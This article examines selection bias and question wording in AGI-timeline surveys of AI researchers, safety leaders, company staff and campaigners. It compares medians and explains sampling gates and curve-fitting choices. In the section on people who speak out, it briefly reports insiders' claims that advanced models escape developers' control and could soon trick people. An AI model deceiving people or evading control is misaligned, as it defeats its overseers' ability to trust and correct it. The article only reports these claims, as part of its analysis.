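# Selection bias in surveys of AI safety advocates and insiders, and how to weigh their timelines

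## What timeline surveys ask, and whom

In discussions of artificial intelligence, a timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach some stated level of ability, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do most or all of the work humans do, though each survey team defines it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists expert surveys among the main methods of forecasting AGI, along with prediction markets, models that extrapolate from computing power, and scenario analysis.

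The answers depend heavily on who gives them. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, gave a median AGI date of 2033. When the project AI Impacts asked AI researchers a similar question in December 2024, their answer was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives later dates from a standing panel called LEAP. The panel's experts gave 2050, and its superforecasters, people with top records on resolved forecasting questions, gave 2047. Both LEAP dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

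The safety leaders' and LEAP experts' timelines differ by seventeen years. Some of the gap may be due to knowledge, since people who work on AI safety follow the technology closely and a few of them test systems before release. Some of it is probably due to selection, because someone who expects AGI in 2080 has little reason to build a career around its dangers. The survey organisers also did not all ask the same question.

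| Date asked | Who answered | Respondents | What has to exist | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | AI safety leaders at the Summit on Existential Security | 59 | AGI: AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| December 2024 | Researchers with papers at six leading AI venues | 1,580 in the whole survey | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
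| December 2024 | The same researchers | 1,580 in the whole survey | Full automation of labour: for every occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | At least 264, counting experts and superforecasters together | AGI: commercial AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
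| April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | As above | As above | 2047, if before 2100 |
| October 2026 | Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | About 1,900 | "General AI": one unified system that passes, among other tests, a two-hour adversarial Turing test | November 2030 |

The table holds six answers to five different questions. AI Impacts defines HLMI by tasks and full automation of labour by occupations. The two dates are 56 years apart, and Portfolio reports that the survey's authors do not know why the difference is so large. A looser definition can even put the date in the past. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of 103 AI researchers polled in early October 2026 said AGI already exists, where AGI meant a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The poll is too small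 to be strong evidence, but it would be hard to give the same answer to the question about 90% of all roles.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) often serves as the comparison group. The Forecasting Research Institute counted 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people from AI policy on the panel at its launch in 2025, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Only 20 of the industry members, about one in seventeen of all the experts, worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

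For the AGI question, panellists forecast whether, and when, more than half of their fellow panellists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gives an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. The 2050 date assumes that it does, so a 50% date without that condition would be later. The Forecasting Research Institute itself misreported a result that depended on similar wording. It first reported in *Introducing LEAP* that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030. It then corrected this, because 23% was the share of panellists whom the average expert expected to judge that scenario the closest match.

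The date in the table's first column matters too. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, put the question in the last row to users of Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts. The combined median was June 2033 at the end of October 2025. By 26 October 2026 it had moved up to 8 November 2030, with half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. The researchers' HLMI date has also moved earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The researchers answered fourteen months before the safety leaders, so part of the nine-year gap between the two groups may be due only to the age of the data. Metaculus users are not a random sample either, since they choose which questions to answer, but their date makes it hard to treat 2033 as an outlier that only people in AI safety would give.

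### What a 50% date means

A 50% date is the year by which a person thinks AGI is as likely as not to exist, though it is easy to misread as a prediction that AGI will arrive in that year. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten, who writes often on AI, gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His 25% and 75% dates are 18 years apart, and he leaves a 25% chance that such AI arrives after 2045.

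The spread of many people's medians is different from one person's uncertainty, and usually much narrower. At the summit, the middle half of the 50% dates ran from 2031 to 2036, which measures how far the 59 respondents disagreed about the midpoint. If all 59 had written 2033, the spread would have been zero, even if each allowed a fair chance of 2060. Reading 2031–2036 as the safety leaders' margin of error therefore makes them seem surer than they are. The organisers invited people to add a 25% date (48 did, with a median of 2030) but didn't ask for a 75% date, so their results don't show how long a delay the respondents had in mind. The LEAP experts gave both a 25% date (2039) and a 75% date (2065), on the same condition as before.

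AI Impacts calculates its 50% date differently. Each respondent gives a few pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's pairs and then combine the curves, as Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). The published date is the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%, which need not equal the median of people's own 50% dates. For example, if three people's 50% dates are 2030, 2035 and 2060, the median is 2035. But if the probabilities they give for 2035 are 60%, 50% and 10%, the average is 40%, so an averaged curve reaches 50% some years later.

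A timeline forecasts when AGI will arrive, while takeoff is how fast AI improves afterward, once it does much of the research that improves it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that if every advance that speeds up AI research also makes the next advance easier, decades of progress could happen in years. A Metaculus question comes close to measuring takeoff speed by asking how many months will pass between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligent AI. The median of 357 forecasters was 28.1 months, with a middle range from about eight months to nearly ten years. Someone can expect AGI in 2029 followed by a slow takeoff, or AGI in 2050 followed by a very fast one, so a survey that asks only for a date doesn't measure how fast a takeoff respondents expect.

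### From a population to a sample

A survey's population is the whole group whose opinion the surveyor wants to know. The sampling frame is the list the surveyor draws names from, and the sample is the people who answer. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a 2024 survey whose population was AI researchers and whose frame was a list of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. The team emailed 19,874 addresses, and 2,052 people replied, about 10%. After the team removed those it had invited by mistake, 1,580 were left.

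People drop out at each of these steps. If dropping out is unrelated to the answer a person would have given, it mainly makes the estimate less precise. If it is related, the result is selection bias. This bias can arise before anyone sends an invitation. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks its sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. If company researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, then 2042 is somewhat too late as an estimate of what AI researchers in general expect.

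Nonresponse bias is the part of selection bias that arises when the people who reply to a survey differ from the invited people who don't. Suppose a surveyor invites 1,000 people, half of whom would answer 2035 and half 2055, so the true average is 2045. If 10% of each half reply, the average reply is still 2045, even though 900 people didn't respond. If instead 20% of the early half and 10% of the late half reply, the survey gets 100 answers of 2035 and 50 of 2055, and the average falls to about 2042. A low response rate is therefore a reason to check whether respondents and nonrespondents think differently, but it doesn't prove that they do.

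AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methods of the 2023 survey discusses a real case of this. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk, so that worried researchers would have no special reason to open it. The project's leader grants that AI safety researchers were probably still more likely to reply, but she thinks they are few. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them, which is a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety. Another difference in response rates biased the results in the other direction. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI earlier than others did but replied at 84% of the usual rate, which made the survey's date too late.

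No such check is possible for the summit, because nobody keeps a list of AI safety leaders against which to compare the 59.

### Four groups behind the word "insider"

Reports on these surveys use "insider" for people with very different levels of access to the technology. Chief executives of AI companies have the most. They know how unreleased models perform, how much computing power their company has on order and what it plans to build with it. Nobody samples them for surveys, but reporters and officials ask for their timelines because they decide what gets built. The executives also offer dates unprompted, to audiences that include investors. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected several of their forecasts, which differ despite the executives' access to confidential information. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans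 at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a longer timeline of five to ten years, possibly towards the lower end.

Company staff know their own part of the work better than the whole. An engineer who trains models learns the results before the public does but may know little about the budget for the next model. Interviewers often seek staff out because they might contradict their employers. Palisade Research, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety team members are overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. One of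 the twelve, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, herself suggested treating her views with suspicion because the company pays her. Staff and outside researchers do seem to differ, at least on takeoff. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the leading companies.

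Many safety researchers are also company staff, while others work at nonprofits, universities or government institutes. They know most about how models behave in tests. A researcher at a nonprofit may have tested a system before its release without knowing what the company will train next. People in the field ask them for timelines because the answers affect funding and career decisions. The summit's organisers included their AGI question in the same survey as questions about which risks deserve more resources.

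Volunteers and campaigners, such as members of groups that want AI development paused, have the least private information about the technology. They usually rely on published test results, the news, and public statements by researchers and executives. Their dates may be sensible but are largely second-hand, so counting a campaigner's date alongside that of the executive who inspired it adds very little. Campaigners may know politics at first hand, including how ready legislators are to act, which bears on whether governments will slow AI companies down. Their own organisations poll them to plan, and journalists call them because they are willing to talk.

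For all four groups, the word "optimistic" can mislead. In writing on timelines it usually means expecting AI soon, not expecting it to go well. The Forecasting Research Institute uses it this way when it discusses whether company employees are more optimistic than others about fast gains. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Both count as optimists in the timeline sense. Among the summit's respondents, those with earlier AGI dates tended to give higher odds of extinction or permanent disempowerment, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). The Forecasting Research Institute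 has also used the word in its everyday sense, writing in 2026 that experts view AI more optimistically than the public. It found that 57.5% of the experts, against 42.0% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

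## Tracing how a sample came about

Safety researchers, campaigners and chief executives come to be surveyed in very different ways, but survey reports tend to leave this out and start with the answers. To judge how far to trust the respondents' timelines, a reader has to work out who else could have been in the sample but wasn't.

### Five gates

Anyone whose timeline appears in a survey of insiders joined the field, joined a particular organisation in it, received an invitation to the survey, replied, and agreed to let the surveyor publish the answer. At each step, readers can ask who dropped out and whether their timeline was the reason. A timeline can also be linked to dropping out indirectly. For example, a person may stay out of AI safety because they think the danger is small, and people who think so may also tend to expect AGI late.

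People decide whether to join the field years before anyone surveys them, which makes this gate the hardest to check. Some who stay out still work on AI. Researchers who worry about the harms of present-day systems and think AGI is far off often call themselves AI ethicists, so a survey of "AI safety" people will miss them. Others join and later leave. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said in a Palisade Research interview that he would quit if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Colleagues who stopped believing that about their own work may already have left, and a survey of current staff would miss them.

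Where people choose to work narrows the group again. If a founder says publicly that AGI is five years away, those who find that absurd will probably apply elsewhere. The effect is likely weaker at a large AI company, where many people come for the pay or the engineering.

Surveyors often choose by hand whom to invite. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a loose collection of interviews with people in the field, acknowledges that this introduced a selection bias, since everyone invited already gave some credence to the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

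Response is the easiest stage of selection to measure, because surveyors know how many invitations they sent. People who reply but skip the timeline question are effectively nonrespondents for the timeline results. Selection at publication is easy to overlook. Respondents may refuse to let the surveyor use an answer, or the surveyor may withhold some answers.

The effects of the gates multiply. Suppose again that half of an invented population expect AGI in 2035 and half in 2055. If the early half are 1.2 times as likely to reply and nothing else differs, they make up 55% of the sample and the average falls from 2045 to about 2044. Now suppose the early half are also twice as likely to have joined the field, and one and a half times as likely to have joined the organisation. The three ratios multiply to 3.6, so early answers make up 78% of the sample and the average falls to about 2039. Even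 if everyone invited replied, the average would rise only to 2040, because a high response rate limits the bias from who replies but not the bias from who joined the field or the organisation.

A practical way to trace a sample is to record how many people reached each stage of selection and how many passed it. Both counts matter. If a survey received 59 answers, the stages after the invitation can't have skewed the sample much if 60 people were invited, but they might have skewed it a great deal if 300 were.

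### The summit survey of February 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security. The centre is a nonprofit that supports effective altruism, a movement to do the most good for a given effort. The summit is much smaller than the centre's main conferences and deals with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The organisers surveyed attendees before the event.

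Of the counts needed for the five gates, the organisers report only one, the 59 people who answered and agreed to publication. They do not say how many people they invited, how many attended, or how many answered but withheld consent. They concede in a note that relying on consent adds a sampling bias to the one from attendance. The consent bias could run either way, since a leader might be reluctant to publish a forecast of 2028 or one of 2060. It is probably small, because the organisers published totals and unsigned comments, which carried little risk for respondents. Not knowing how many attendees never answered is a more serious problem.

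The answers suggest who is missing from the sample. The 50% dates ran from 2027 to 2045, with a mean of 2034. Of the respondents, 22% gave 2030 or earlier and 73% gave 2035 or earlier. On the LEAP panel, by contrast, at least half the experts gave 2050 or later, even on the assumption that AGI arrives this century. The two groups answered different questions, but a random draw of 59 informed people would surely have included someone with a date in the 2050s. Either such people don't become safety leaders or people who follow the technology this closely have stopped believing in late dates, and the survey results don't show which.

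When the organisers published the results, several readers argued with them about the sample.

One critic wrote that the organisers had selected heavily for a single cluster of views, the one common among effective altruists and at two of their hubs, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. He guessed that this cluster accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. One of the organisers accepted the description as fair for an event focused on existential risk. A second critic said that this reply missed the point, because other groups worry about existential risk too. He named five:

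- the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations
- PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI
- academic machine learning researchers
- people who study how many AI systems and human institutions behave together
- Anthropic's staff, who are readier than most to see their company race ahead

An attendee reckoned that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

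The missing academics would probably have moved the median date later, since the AI researchers in AI Impacts' survey put HLMI in 2042. The effect of including more campaigners or more Anthropic staff is much less clear. The second critic also doubted the label "AI safety leaders", since a gathering of that size mixes a few people who shape opinion with many who don't. If the many take their dates from the few, the 59 answers are not independent.

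The first critic also called the process an echo chamber, because attendees had received memos by prominent people in the community, some of which the organisers put on a reading list, and then answered a survey whose results were presented as the view of the field's leaders. The organiser replied that staff had highlighted some memos at the start but soon ranked them by attendees' votes. He added that many attendees had probably answered the survey before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, though he didn't have complete data on which came first. He granted that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than the critic implied.

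The organiser has the stronger argument about timelines, though for a reason he didn't give. The disputed memos argued for more work on the danger that a small group uses AI to seize power. They may help explain why 73% of respondents wanted more resources for that problem, but they are a poor explanation for the median timeline of 2033.

A reader pointed out that people with very late dates are less likely to become safety leaders, which is the objection that bears most directly on the dates. The organisers warn that their risk figures probably lean towards the views of people who had already concluded that the risks deserve dedicated work, but they don't extend this warning to the dates.

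Their data give the objection some support. Respondents with dates up to 2032 leaned towards spending more on the problem of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards spending less. If a date of 2038 already makes a safety leader less interested in the problem the field was founded to address, people with a date of 2070 plausibly never joined the field.

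### Conjecture's staff in 2023

An older survey shows that respondents can have extreme fears about AI without giving equally extreme timelines. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, polled its own staff in April 2023 and published the results a month later (Conjecture, 2023). Twenty-three people replied, but the company didn't report how many it had asked.

Conjecture's respondents answered two questions about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median was 70% for a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI, and 80% for one caused by AI in any way, including deliberate misuse. Nobody answered below 10% on either question. According to SMARTmania, 10% was the median answer in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, in which 1,489 researchers gave their odds of extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment. Part of the gap between the two groups comes from the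 wording, because Conjecture set no time limit and a longer period allows for more disasters, but wording probably doesn't account for most of it.

Eighteen people gave a 50% date. All of the dates fell from 2027 to 2035, and most were 2030 or 2035. The Metaculus date at the time was 2031. On this comparison, the company's staff had roughly the same timelines as the users of a general forecasting site, even though the typical staff member expected catastrophe.

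Maris Sala, who ran Conjecture's survey, used Metaculus's definition of AGI and its forecasting tool so that staff could be compared with the site's users. She thought the answers were probably anchored to 2031, meaning that respondents had seen that date and adjusted from it. If so, the staff's forecasts were close to Metaculus's partly because of copying. Respondents were also much less certain than their 50% dates suggest. Their 75% dates had a median of 2039 and ranged from 2029 to 2300. Five of the 23 gave no date, one of them because they rejected the premise. If the other four also doubted that anyone can date AGI, the timeline results leave out the most sceptical fifth of the group, while the risk results include them.

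Metaculus is a doubtful benchmark too, because its users also choose to be there. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers that autumn, their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047, twelve years later than the latest 50% date at Conjecture. The true gap is smaller, because HLMI is a demanding standard. Still, selection on dates looks weak only if we treat Metaculus as neutral.

Even so, it makes sense for the two kinds of selection to differ in strength. If a safety company attracts people for their worry, regardless of their timelines, its staff will have unusual timelines only to the extent that worry and early dates go together. The two were only weakly correlated at the 2026 summit. But the people there had already been selected, and a correlation usually shrinks in a group selected for being high on one of the two variables, so the link may be stronger among informed people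 in general.

One reader of the Conjecture results thought them nearly worthless as evidence. As he remembered it, the company's founder put the chance of doom at about 90% and had set the company up to work on safety assuming very short timelines. People who join such a company will tend to agree with its founder whether or not the founder is right. He added that he would have learned much more from the same numbers if they had come from Facebook's AI staff. This is an extreme case of the organisation gate. The staff's answers about risk fit his account well, but their dates fit less well, because they were not clearly earlier than the Metaculus crowd's, as they should have been if the founder had recruited for very short timelines.

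### Volunteers

Nobody seems to have published a survey of when volunteers at PauseAI, or at any similar group, expect AGI. Statements about these volunteers' timelines are therefore guesses, usually based on what a group's leaders say.

PauseAI describes itself as a community of volunteers and local groups, coordinated by a nonprofit, that wants governments to pause the development of superhuman AI. The leadership of PauseAI US, the American branch, describes a coalition of people who want a pause for whatever reason, so members may not all expect superhuman AI soon. Some fear extinction. Others are artists angry about copyright and lost work, members of the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA who want control over digital copies of themselves, climate activists, campaigners against deepfakes, or diplomats concerned about inequality between rich and poor countries.

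Most of these concerns don't depend on an AGI date. An illustrator who has lost commissions to image generators would have the same complaint if AGI were a century away. One person who wrote to the American group doubted both that AI would cause human extinction and that any "singularity" was near, but worried about misinformation, plagiarism, job losses and the climate, and asked how the movement planned to appeal to people with those views. If it does attract them, its members will include people with very long timelines.

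By contrast, most of the people who run the various PauseAI groups fear extinction most, according to the same account. A poll of organisers could therefore give quite different dates from a poll of everyone who has been to a protest, and a report that called both groups "PauseAI" would hide the difference.

Joining probably filters volunteers less by timeline than it filters professionals, because going to a protest takes an afternoon, while joining a safety organisation can mean changing careers. Replying to a survey may filter volunteers more. PauseAI coordinates mostly on the chat platform Discord, so a poll posted there would mostly reach people who spend their evenings on the cause, and those are likely to be the members who think time is short. Anyone who runs such a survey should ask members why they joined and report their timelines separately for each motive.

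The nearest published numbers come from informal polls of readers of an online forum for effective altruists. The median reader favoured pausing AI if a particular event happened or a threshold was reached, and put AGI in the mid to late 2030s. The readers chose whether to vote and aren't PauseAI members, so the polls are weak evidence about volunteers. They do show that people can support a conditional pause without having a shorter timeline than the summit's.

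### Samples made by speaking out

Some of the best-known evidence about insiders comes from people who chose to speak publicly rather than from surveys. In these cases, most of the selection happens at the last stage, when people decide whether to speak.

Palisade Research had recorded 22 interviews and published twelve of them when SMARTmania reported on the series. Palisade says that the people who agreed to be interviewed were mainly those with something to say, and it doesn't claim that they are representative. It also says that it broadly agrees with Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, so interviewees knew they were talking to a sympathetic organisation. The series covers the companies unevenly, and only one of the twelve interviewees, Jeffrey Ladish, came from Anthropic. He left the company because he thinks AI development needs real government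 oversight.

The figures the press reported from these interviews were odds of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put them at about one half. Nanda put them at 10% or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Their estimates differ by up to a factor of five, even though both people were selected in the same way. Interviews like these are useful for the reasons people give, which a reader can check. They show that some insiders hold a view, but not how many do.

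Speaking out can also bring rewards. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups for people who criticise AI companies, while granting that this doesn't invalidate their warnings. This matters for sampling because the rewards go to people with something alarming to report, not to an engineer who expects AGI around 2050 and isn't much worried.

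Anonymity makes people more willing to speak, but it doesn't remove other kinds of selection. In November 2026, at least 24 sources told the news site Axios that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic can't control their most advanced models, according to Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026). Those sources still had to be people whom the reporters could find and who would talk to them. The headline also adds a timeline that is missing from the quotation. It says "soon", but the researcher quoted about models that trick people gave no date, only the condition that companies keep trying to make the models much smarter.

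The largest sample of this kind comes from the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatures that day in *Pacing the Frontier*, which has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Of the total, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The count later rose to 1,324, according to the blogger Simon Willison.

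The letter's more than a thousand signatures can't be counted as survey answers of "soon". According to the letter, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and the resulting acceleration is hard to predict. A signatory can agree that the companies believe this and still have a timeline of 2050.

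Seventy signatories added comments, and most of those gave no date. Michael Tontchev of Meta wrote that superhuman AI is likely within 3 to 10 years. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI described other people's views, writing that many experts think an intelligence explosion is plausible within two years. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option of slowing down in case it becomes so. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly prepared attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted it planned properly. The 70 who commented are about 6% of the signatories, so a count of their timelines would describe only the small group who chose to comment.

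Employers' attitudes also complicate the count. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. Signing carried little risk at those two companies, and some people may have signed because everyone around them was doing so. Still, nearly a quarter of all signatories withheld their names. The difference between 533 signatures at Anthropic and 62 at Meta may reflect different beliefs, different attitudes among bosses, or how widely colleagues shared the letter. Nobody can tell which without knowing how many people at each company saw it.

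These samples also overlap. Nanda and Mary Phuong, both interviewed by Palisade, signed the letter, and so did Coxon and Evan Hubinger, whose warnings made headlines in September. A reader who counts the interviews, the letter and the resignation as three separate pieces of evidence is partly counting the same people more than once.

### What a staff poll could add

Set side by side, the counts show how little anyone knows about the people outside these samples.

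| Sample | People who could have answered | People who answered | In the published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 19,874 addresses emailed | 2,052 | 1,580 |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | Not published | Not published | 59 |
| Conjecture staff, April 2023 | Not published | 23 | 22 on each risk question, 18 on dates |
| Palisade interviews, 2026 | Not published | 22 recorded | 12 at the time of the press report |
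| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July 2026 | Unknown | 1,134 signed | 867 by name, 267 anonymously |

An AI company could fill in the second column for its own staff, because it has a complete list of them. It could invite everyone, or a random few hundred, and report how many replied. It could also compare safety researchers with the engineers and salespeople who never speak to reporters. None of the large companies seems to have published such a poll on timelines. Conjecture published one, but it was a small company founded to work on safety, so its staff don't represent those at OpenAI or Google.

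Outsiders can attempt something similar. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the industry, has invited staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take a survey about raising concerns at work. The survey is anonymous, and AIWI relies on its recruitment routes to make sure that respondents are employees. A timeline survey could use the same method, but it would reach only the people those routes reach. A poll run by the company wouldn't have that limit, but management would decide whether to publish the result. A company about to sell shares might be more willing to announce that its engineers expect AGI by 2030 than that they expect it in 2045.

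## Making answers to different questions comparable

If a surveyor asks one random sample of AI researchers when AI could do 90% of jobs, and another when it could do all of them, the two medians will differ even though neither sample is biased. It therefore makes sense to compare the questions before comparing the respondents, to avoid blaming selection bias for a gap that the wording produced.

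*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) deals with the odds of catastrophe rather than with dates, but it shows how hard it is to compare surveys. The median answer from the audience at a Harvard event put the chance of human extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment at 40–60%, while the median AI researcher in AI Impacts' 2023 survey said 5%. The audience chose to come, which probably explains some of the gap. But the Harvard poll also added a qualification to AI Impacts' question, offered ranges to tick instead of a blank to fill in, and took place more than two years later. The two results alone don't show how much each difference contributed.

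AI Impacts can isolate the effect of wording in its own surveys, because it assigns versions of a question to respondents at random.

### Two dates from one survey

In 2023, 1,714 researchers answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 answered the one about full automation of labour. The 50% dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. In December 2024 they were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio. Selection can't explain these gaps, because respondents were randomly assigned to the questions. The 2024 dates are 56 years apart, about six times the nine-year gap between the researchers' HLMI date and the safety leaders' date of 2033.

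Respondents put full automation decades later than HLMI, even though the two definitions look almost interchangeable. HLMI sets a standard for every task, and full automation sets the same standard for every occupation. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. A job is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, and full automation should arrive no later than HLMI.

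*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) points to some differences between the questions that may matter. Only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The others first gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named a job they thought would be among the last to go, and then dated full automation. The instruction about disruption probably explains little of the gap between 2047 and 2116, because respondents would have to think it likely that some disaster will hold science back for decades. Naming one of the last jobs to go is a more promising explanation, because it makes people think of the hardest case just before they answer.

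The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspected in *AI Impacts Survey* that respondents had not thought very hard about their answers. He asked whether they really expect the world to stay normal for generations after machines can do everything better than people, including AI research. If he is right, neither date is reliable to within a decade or two.

The HLMI date has some independent support. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they began working in it. Extrapolating those rates gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This is weak evidence, since each person judged only one area and the calculation ignores any acceleration.

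Practised forecasters' answers also depend on definitions. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. In a follow-up survey, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or something comparably profound.

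Readers seldom see the later of AI Impacts' two dates, the one for full automation. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. AI Impacts has also left out the later date. Its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) admits that the headline "biasedly" left out the full-automation answers.

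### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also asks for timelines in two forms. It gives half of its respondents fixed years and asks for probabilities ("How likely is HLMI within 20 years?"), and gives the other half fixed probabilities and asks for years ("In how many years will there be a 50% chance of HLMI?"). Someone with a settled opinion should give consistent answers to both.

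The form of a question matters a great deal. Adamczewski looked at forecasts of when the work of retail salespeople would be automated. Among respondents asked for the year by which this was 50% likely, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. Among those asked for the probability by 2043, only about half gave 50% or more. The two shares would be roughly equal if the form made no difference.

Among respondents who answered in years, the median estimate for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. Among those who answered in probabilities, the median was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. AI Impacts' published date combines answers from both halves of the sample.

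This affects the comparison with the Summit on Existential Security, whose organisers asked in which year the chance would reach 50% and reported the plain median. The comparable figure from the 2023 researchers is 20 years, or 2043, rather than the published 2047. The published date was five years earlier in the 2024 survey. If the plain median also moved five years earlier, it would now be about 2038, five years after the safety leaders' date instead of nine. This is a rough guess, because answers in the two halves of the survey may not have moved by the same amount.

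Some surveyors ask for a "best guess" instead. The median respondent in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* gave 2032 as a best guess for AGI and was 90% confident it would arrive by 2040. A best guess may mean the single most likely year. For someone who thinks AGI will probably come soon but might take a century, that year falls before the 50% date. So 2032 and the Summit's 2033 are answers to different questions, even though they are only a year apart.

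### How the analysis moves the headline

Adamczewski published his reanalysis of the 2023 answers on 16 December 2024, according to *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post that drew attention to it. He changed how the analysts fit a curve to each person's answers, how they combine the curves, and which answers they include.

The choice of curve mattered least. AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers, but a curve of this type has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three answers exactly. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, and the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. When Adamczewski switched to curves that pass through all three points, the combined result hardly changed.

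AI Impacts averages the probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski takes their median. If five people put the chance of full automation by 2040 at 2%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%, the average is about 32% and the median is 5%. In the real data, the median starts below the average and overtakes it in later years, so the combined forecast looks more confident, but the 50% date moves very little. Averaging the years themselves would not work because a few people give enormous numbers, which pushed the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI to about 457,000 years.

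The large change came when Adamczewski pooled the HLMI and full-automation answers with equal weight, because he took them to concern the same event. He got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. AI Impacts' own HLMI curve had reached those levels in 2031, 2047 and 2110. The 50% date moved 26 years later almost entirely because he included the full-automation answers, which most reports leave out.

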